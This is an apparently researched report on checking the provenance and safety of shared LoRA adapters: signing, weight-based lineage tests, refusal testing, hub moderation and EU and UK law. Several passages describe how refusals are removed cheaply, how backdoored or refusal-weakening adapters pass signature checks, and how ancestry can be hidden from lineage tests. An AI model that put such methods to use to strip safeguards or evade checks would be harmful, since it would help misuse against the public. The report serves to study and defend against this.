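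1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file.
2. The software puts all the hashes in one list, called a manifest.
3. The software signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the signature in a separate file.
4. The downloader's software uses the matching public key to confirm that this publisher signed the manifest.
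5. The downloader's software recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If any differ, the check fails.

The manifest covers the settings file as well as the weights, so nobody can change the stated base model without invalidating the signature. But the signature is still valid if the publisher named the wrong base model.

Signing is most useful for detecting tampering between the publisher and the user. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, users had to rely on the company's finding that the intruder had not altered public models. If the models had been signed, users could have checked this themselves.

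Signing an adapter needn't cost a small publisher much. OMS accepts company certificates, works with keys that publishers make themselves, and supports Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates to people who log in with an existing account. To verify a Sigstore signature, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the downloader enters the publisher's claimed identity and the login provider that confirms it. Verification links the adapter to an account but may not reveal the person behind it.

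According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the signing standard NVIDIA uses, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting it. One of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model is Meta's Llama 3.1, where the signature is evidence that NVIDIA published that copy, not that Meta did.

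A signature no longer matches once someone converts the file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied quantized models, which people commonly run on their own computers and usually get from a third party. The third party can sign its copy, but a dishonest one can sign a backdoored copy just as easily. To show that a copy came faithfully from the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. None of the 198 popular repositories they examined recorded enough information to do this. The obstacle seems to be mostly incomplete records. Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four repositories and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

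Merging adapters causes the same problem, because the merged weights match none of the original signatures. Anyone who publishes a merge could solve this by recording the base model, the adapters and the proportion of each, so that others could repeat the merge and compare the result.

### Inferring parentage from weights

If the records are missing or doubtful, investigators can look for a model's parent with a lineage test, which compares models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's, while the weights of separately trained models have little in common.

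*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) introduces a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and compares the sample with samples from 37 well-known base models. One of its four measures is the cosine between the two sets of weights. On this measure, a quantized copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines the four measures into a probability and names a parent only if the probability is at least 0.90.

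In a test on 15 public models with well-documented origins, the tool identified the correct parent for 13. It gave no firm result for the other two, which are types it isn't yet designed to identify. It also produced no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Even if those comparisons were independent, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%, and they weren't fully independent because they reused the same few models.

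Bin Adil and Aamir's test also didn't count a wrong parent from the same family as a negative case, since the two models are related. But these mistakes matter most for adapters, whose stated base is likely to be wrong in this way, for example by naming Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3, or a safety-tuned model instead of its pre-trained checkpoint. When two members of a family score almost equally, modelDNA reports a tie.

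Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use what they call centred residual signatures. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the text's internal representation. For each block, they multiply the matrix that produces the correction by the one that reads the block's input. The result is a square matrix M. Training gives M a similar diagonal pattern in unrelated models, so they subtract this pattern:

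R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the entries on M's diagonal, d is its number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder R is specific to one model and its relatives. For two models A and B with n blocks each, the score is the average cosine between matching blocks:

score = (1/n) Σ cos(Rᵢᴬ, Rᵢᴮ)

In a test on small language models with about 30 million weights, 21 related pairs scored at least 0.855 and 24 unrelated pairs scored no more than 0.004. Among public models, two close descendants of Llama 2 scored above 0.99, while CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models with the same architecture scored 0.0004 or less.

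This test also produced no false positives, but seven unrelated models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Under the researchers' calibration method, the lowest rate that seven models can guarantee is 1/(7 + 1), or 12.5%. The score also can't show which of two related models came first. In an experiment on small networks, a deliberate attempt to hide a model's ancestry lowered its score to the level of an unrelated model and reduced its performance by only 1.5%.

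Neither method works on a bare adapter, because both compare the weights of complete models. They should work once the adapter has been merged into its base. Three such merged models averaged 0.998 in Thakur and Khoury's test. But merging won't help a tester who has only the adapter file find out which base it was made for, because an ordinary adapter changes the weights so little that the merged model would resemble whichever base the tester picked. A lineage test can therefore expose a complete model that names a false parent or none at all, but it can't confirm an adapter's stated base.

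modelDNA can also estimate what went into a merge. It looks for shares αᵢ, adding up to 1, for which the merged model's sampled weights y are close to a weighted sum of the candidates' weights xᵢ:

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ

For one merge with published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, the estimates were 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. Such estimates could reveal an uncensored ingredient in an unlabelled merge, but only if the investigator already suspected it and included it among the candidates.

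Other tests use a model's outputs to infer its parent. Ogawa and colleagues' method identified the right parent 74% of the time when given the examples used in fine-tuning. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in most of their tests. The method can cover LoRA fine-tunes but not merges, and it needs the training examples, which a downloader seldom has.

In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether an online service was running a particular known adapter. An auditor could use this method to check that a company hadn't replaced an approved adapter with another. On five services kept back for testing, a setting meant to recognise 95% of true matches also wrongly matched 10% of different adapters. The auditor needs the exact base model and detailed output scores, and letting the models write text freely hid the signal.

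### A valid signature on an unsafe adapter

Suppose a hobbyist trains an adapter on harmless programming problems, names the correct safety-tuned base model and signs the files. The base model complies with 3% of harmful test requests, but this rises to 40% with the adapter attached. The hobbyist doesn't know about the increase because they tested the adapter only on programming.

An adapter can weaken a model's refusals even when its provenance records are accurate. The signature can be valid, the revision hash can match, and a lineage test on the merged model can point to the correct family. The card may truthfully list a dataset of programming problems, which most people would find reassuring, but fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken refusals.

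A record of a refusal test on this adapter attached to this base would have revealed the problem. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes how someone made the model and from what, and a property claim describes a property of the model, such as its score on a named test. Only a property claim would help here.

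To be useful, a signed refusal score would need to include

- the hashes of the adapter and the base model, and the strength at which the tester attached the adapter;
- the test prompts, the judge and any opening instructions to the model;
- the attack success rate and over-refusal rate, with and without the adapter;
- the name of the tester and the date.

A signed refusal score can still be false. Under CoSAI's approach, downloaders decide whose claims to believe and can stop trusting anyone who signs a false one. A score from the hub or an independent tester would therefore be stronger evidence than the publisher's own. Publishers can already enter test results on a Hugging Face card, so a refusal score could go there. OMS also has a section for extra information, but when the standard came out, Maruseac and colleagues said support for that section was still to come.

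A provenance record would mostly confirm the label of an openly uncensored adapter, but even an accurate record could be misleading if the adapter is backdoored. A signature is more useful after someone discovers the backdoor, since hubs and users can then find everything else the same account signed.

### An admission rule for a retriever's pool

A retriever's operator could combine these records with a safety test and admit only adapters that meet four conditions. The table shows what each condition would stop.

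| Condition | Refusals weakened by accident | Refusals removed openly | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact base match | A few cases | No | No |
| Fixed revision | Only if added after approval | Only if added after approval | Only if added after approval |
| Verified publisher | No | No | Discourages it |
| Safety test on the base model | Yes, if the change is large | Yes | Sometimes |

The operator can require that the base named in an adapter's settings file exactly match the model it runs. Checking this takes almost no time. The requirement keeps out adapters made for a pre-trained checkpoint, whose makers may never have trained them to refuse. It also ensures that the safety test covers the combination of adapter and base model that the maker intended. However, it would exclude many contributors who used another version of the model or a re-uploaded copy. In the 80-adapter check,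 only 21 adapters both loaded and named the exact model. If contributors also supplied a hash of the base model's files, the operator could accept identical copies under other names.

With a fixed revision, the operator stores the approved versions of the adapter and the base model and ignores later ones. This prevents a publisher from passing the test and then replacing the files. The main drawback is that the operator must repeat the test for every update it wants to adopt. No contributor is permanently shut out, but those who update often would have to wait, and users would get corrections late.

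The effect of requiring a verified publisher depends on what counts as verification. If an ordinary login is enough, hardly any contributor is excluded, but a dishonest publisher can open a new account. Accepting only registered organisations would make it riskier to plant a backdoor, but would also exclude hobbyists, students without an institution's backing and anyone who publishes under a pseudonym. Checking identities takes staff time and doesn't prevent honest mistakes like the programming adapter.

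The safety test is the only condition that deals with both accidental weakening and open removal of safeguards, but it takes the most work. Doing the easier checks first would reduce that work. If 1,000 candidates resembled the 80-adapter sample, about 260 would remain after the base check. Testing those with the 450 prompts of XSTest would produce about 117,000 answers to score, instead of 450,000 for all 1,000.

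The operator also has to choose limits for attack success rate and over-refusal. With 200 harmful prompts, an adapter with a true attack success rate of 10% would usually score between 6% and 14%, so a limit only one or two percentage points above the base model's rate would reject some adapters by chance.

Requiring contributors to pay for the test would shut out many hobbyists. If the operator paid, it might skip adapters with few expected users, or those in languages without a good set of test prompts. The test would also reject some adapters with legitimate uses, such as security research, that require answering questions a general assistant should refuse.

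Meeting all four conditions would not make every mixture safe, because adapters that pass individually can weaken the model's refusals when combined. An operator could use one adapter at a time or test the mixtures its retriever chooses most often.

### Which parts are already in use

Existing hubs and systems apply parts of this rule. Hugging Face keeps old revisions, so an operator can pin one, and it displays the stated base model without checking it. The server vLLM doesn't load new adapters while running unless the operator allows it, which in effect gives the operator a fixed list. NVIDIA's signatures meet the publisher condition only for models that NVIDIA publishes. CoSAI recommends that hubs verify signatures on uploaded models and suggests that they could reject those with invalid signatures.

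The main experiments for three of the retrieval systems, LoraRetriever, LoRAWeaver and LoRAuter, each used adapters made for a single base model, so the adapters matched their base. Stylus filtered its image adapters by Civitai's labels. None of the four systems tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests with a new adapter, so nothing in the three language-model designs would keep out the hobbyist's programming adapter.

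## What open sharing adds to the risk, and what rules apply

Screening adapters takes work and shuts out some contributors. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm shared adapters add beyond what people could already do with public models. People who debate open models call this added harm marginal risk.

### The argument that adapters add little

The strongest argument against worrying about adapter collections has three premises:

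1. Anyone can download capable base models, including pre-trained checkpoints that never learned to refuse.
2. Removing a safety-tuned model's refusals is cheap.
3. People who are determined to misuse a model will remove its refusals themselves if nobody has done it for them.

If all three are true, a collection of ready-made adapters gives a determined misuser little that is new.

The first premise is true, and it matters more as public models improve. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, the downloadable model GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. That ability comes from the model itself. Even if a hub deleted every uncensored copy, the original model would still be public, and its refusals would be the only barrier to using that ability.

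The second premise is also well supported. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid much of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples. A year later, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal activations could determine whether it refused a request. Heretic, a free tool, now removes refusals from mainstream models.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone on a mass scale is a different matter. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, defends uncensored models. He says removing refusals turns a model into "an answering machine" and doesn't mean anyone will use it for harm. Arditi says he feels "a bit torn".

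The argument is strongest for determined people. Suppose 1,000 people want an uncensored model and 100 of them would make one if they had to. A hub that offers a finished model adds little for those 100, but it also supplies the other 900. How much risk that adds depends on how many of the 900 would do harm, which nobody has measured.

### Replies to the argument

A collection also reaches people who never looked for an unsafe model. Someone who downloads the adapter LeetCoder wants help with programming, and without it would probably have kept using a model that refuses more harmful requests. This is true even if a criminal could easily remove refusals without the collection. Han and Takahashi measured the loss of refusals in LeetCoder, but not any resulting harm. A programmer who asks only about programming may come to no harm, while a company that builds a public chatbot on the same adapter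 has more to lose. It is still conjecture that retrievers deliver such adapters to many people.

Another reply is that a collection reduces the skill and searching that misuse requires. The evidence for this is much better for images than for text. *Deepfakes on Demand* found nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. That is an average of about 430 downloads per model, so one maker's work saved many other people from training their own. (Downloads are not people, and a few popular models probably account for much of the total.)

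Hubs can also help people find and compare these tools. Bouchaud and Semenzin found posts on Hugging Face that scored "undressing" services on cost and on how well they preserved the victim's face. Only 3.6% of the requests to their test apps involved a recognisable public figure, which suggests that most users were targeting ordinary people, though the researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. These findings concern apps that anyone can run in a browser, whereas an adapter still requires some skill because the user has to attach it to a model.

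For language models, the claim about skill is mostly conjecture. Testing it would require giving some unskilled people a finished uncensored model and others only the original model and a tool to uncensor it, then comparing how far each group got. If the tool is easy to use, the finished model may save people little effort.

The last argument is that one bad upload can spread through copies and merges. People copied image adapters on a large scale after a ban at Civitai. Spread through merges is less certain. Aharon and colleagues showed that one faulty adapter can ruin a merged model's ability to do mathematics, but nobody has traced a loss of refusals from a public adapter through a chain of merges.

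### Benefits of open sharing

Adapters let hobbyists, small clinics and others without much money specialise a model. Liu and colleagues found that reusing public adapters gave little gain over training a new one. However, many downloaders lack the labelled examples or equipment to train their own.

Open sharing also lets outsiders inspect adapters. Han and Takahashi could audit public fine-tunes, and Aharon and colleagues could find a mislabelled one, only because the publishers had released the weights. A company's private adapters may have the same faults without anyone outside knowing. But openness helps in this way only if someone does the inspection, and outsiders have probably never tested most public adapters for safety.

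Open sharing can also spread safety improvements. Nvidia's public content-safety adapter was one example in the audit. One group could also train the safety adapters that SafeMERGE and SafeGene need and share them for many others to reuse. So far, such sharing is more a possibility than an established practice.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that open development spreads power, because more people can work on AI that reflects their own needs and values. The company concedes that openness comes with less control over risk. The code-hosting site GitHub makes a similar case for security tools in its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, which allows code that could serve either attack or defence because GitHub considers publication a net benefit to security researchers. An uncensored model can also serve both purposes. For example, a defender may need one to analyse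 malicious code that a safety-tuned model refuses to discuss.

### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. It also forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether the word "designed" covers most uncensored models, because a publisher can remove refusals without intending any particular crime. An adapter that weakens refusals by accident is even less likely to break this rule.

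The policy also requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that others could use an upload to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to the text archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas labels this as a clause for Australian users, so it may not bind everyone. The clause doesn't mention testing refusals. The version captured in October 2026 was still dated April 2025.

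Hugging Face can disable content and suspend accounts for violations. If users flag a model as high risk, it may also show the model less prominently, ask the publisher to make it private, or require people to request access. Publishers can add a "not for all audiences" tag, which displays a warning before the page opens. Current detectors are unreliable, so these milder measures would be a better response to their alerts than deletion. After a false alarm, an honest publisher would lose some visibility but keep the upload.

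### How Hugging Face enforces them

In October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found afterwards that the same publisher still offered another uncensored version, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other publishers were openly marketing models for cyberattacks, and one claimed to have tested its model's ability to produce ransomware. The site hosts thousands of uncensored models, so one removal is weak evidence of how the company treats the rest.

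Much of the enforcement seems to depend on complaints. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described adapters for making sexual images of celebrities, including one who looked like a teenager. Hugging Face removed some after the reporter sent links, but left others up and did not ban the main uploaders. In a public thread about a different case, *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member called no-mad told an app's owner that the company had flagged the app after a private report. The owner could have the page restored by removing the offending material or adding safeguards.

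The findings of Bouchaud and Semenzin led to questions in the US Congress. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked what review the company had applied to image-editing apps before the public could use them. She also asked about its reported statement that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible. She requested answers by 20 August, but the letter created no legal duty.

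That reported statement concerns apps, not adapters. Hugging Face can install a filter on an app that runs on its own servers, but once someone downloads an adapter, the company cannot see the prompts or answers. It can still check the file before the download, as it already does for malware.

Nvidia signed an agreement on 2 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to the community and compatible with competitors' chips. It is unclear whether the purchase will change moderation.

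### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. The ban went further than its rule against sexually explicit images of real people, and moderators could apply it without guessing the publisher's intent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors, which suggests that a hub's business partners can sometimes change its rules faster than its critics can.

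Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the removals. Users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and put thousands of them on Hugging Face. Transformer reports that a public search tool then let anyone find the copies. The ban probably still reduced casual access, because people browsing Civitai would no longer come across these adapters. But the adapters stayed in circulation, and a similar ban on uncensored language models could have the same result unless several hubs acted together.

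### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, models that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission (2025) states in its guidelines that someone who develops such a model and uploads it to a repository is its provider, and the repository's host is not. A hub therefore doesn't take on these duties just by hosting other people's models.

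A person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that the most capable models pose. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

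A small LoRA comes nowhere near this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and LoRA needs somewhat fewer. Suppose someone trains an adapter for a model with 8 billion weights on 50,000 examples of 200 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all:

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, nearly 70,000 times as much. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider.

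The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it weakens a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples takes far less computing than training the adapter above and can do far more damage. Writers at Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, raise a related objection, that they have seen capabilities change quickly after fine-tuning on fairly small datasets. In principle, removing the refusals of a model with systemic risk could count as a significant change even below the threshold, because the Commission calls the threshold only indicative. But the FAQ describes exceeding it as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

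Even a modifier who became a provider would have duties covering only the modification. If the result were free, open-source and without systemic risk, the modifier would not have to write technical documentation, where providers record their test results. The modifier would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A summary for LeetCoder would presumably list programming problems without indicating that the adapter weakens refusals.

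Some hobbyists may fall outside these rules, because the Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether free or paid. The provider duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Laws against tools for intimate images

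The law addresses image tools more directly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, adds a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the ban became applicable on 2 December 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that it covers systems that are designed to generate such material or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. An app that undresses people in photographs is an obvious target, but it is less clear whether the ban covers an adapter on its own, since an adapter can't generate anything until someone attaches it to a model.

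British law is clearer on this point. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing for use in generating fake intimate images of a person. A "thing" includes "information in electronic form", which seems to cover an adapter file. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the maker or supplier meant it for that use. Supplying an adapter that imitates an actor might therefore be an offence if its publisher recommended attaching it to a pornographic image model, but not if the publisher advertised it for portraits.

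The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent such images from being made without the person's consent. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026, and the Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October.

A hub has a defence if it didn't know it was storing such a tool and, after finding out, promptly removed it or blocked access to it. This gives hubs a strong reason to act on reports but little reason to search for unreported tools. In 2025, Hugging Face received a list of such adapters and left some of them up. A hub subject to this law could lose the defence by doing the same.

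A second offence, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers tools for generating child sexual abuse images. It also applies to possession, so a person could commit it by keeping such an adapter without sharing it. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence had not come into force by late August 2026. Neither offence covers an adapter that only makes a chatbot refuse less.

### Who should do the checking

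None of these hub policies or laws requires the publisher of an ordinary language-model adapter to test whether it weakens refusals. The table compares who could do that testing, using XSTest's 450 prompts as the example.

| Who does the work | Answers to score | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | 450 per adapter | Knows the training data and can fix the adapter | Can skip the test or lie about it |
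| Hub | 45 million for 100,000 adapters | One test serves every downloader | High cost, and no control after download |
| Operator of a retrieval system | 450,000 for a pool of 1,000 | Can test the combinations that its users receive | Protects only its own users |
| User | 450 per adapter | Can test for their own purpose | Often lacks the skill or equipment |

Publishers are in the best position to prevent accidents. They can add safety examples during training, usually with little loss of accuracy, and they can withhold an adapter that turns out to be unsafe. These measures don't protect against a publisher who wants to remove refusals or hide a backdoor.

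A hub could reduce its costs by testing popular adapters first. If use of 100,000 language-model adapters were as concentrated as in the image-generation service described earlier, testing the 5,000 most used would cover about half of all use and produce 2.25 million answers to score. Publishing the scores would be less drastic than deleting adapters, and people who want an uncensored model for legitimate work could still find one.

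Leaving safety testing to users is the least efficient option, because everyone who downloads an adapter has to repeat the same test, and most probably won't. In a retrieval system, users may see only the answer, so only the operator can realistically test the adapters.
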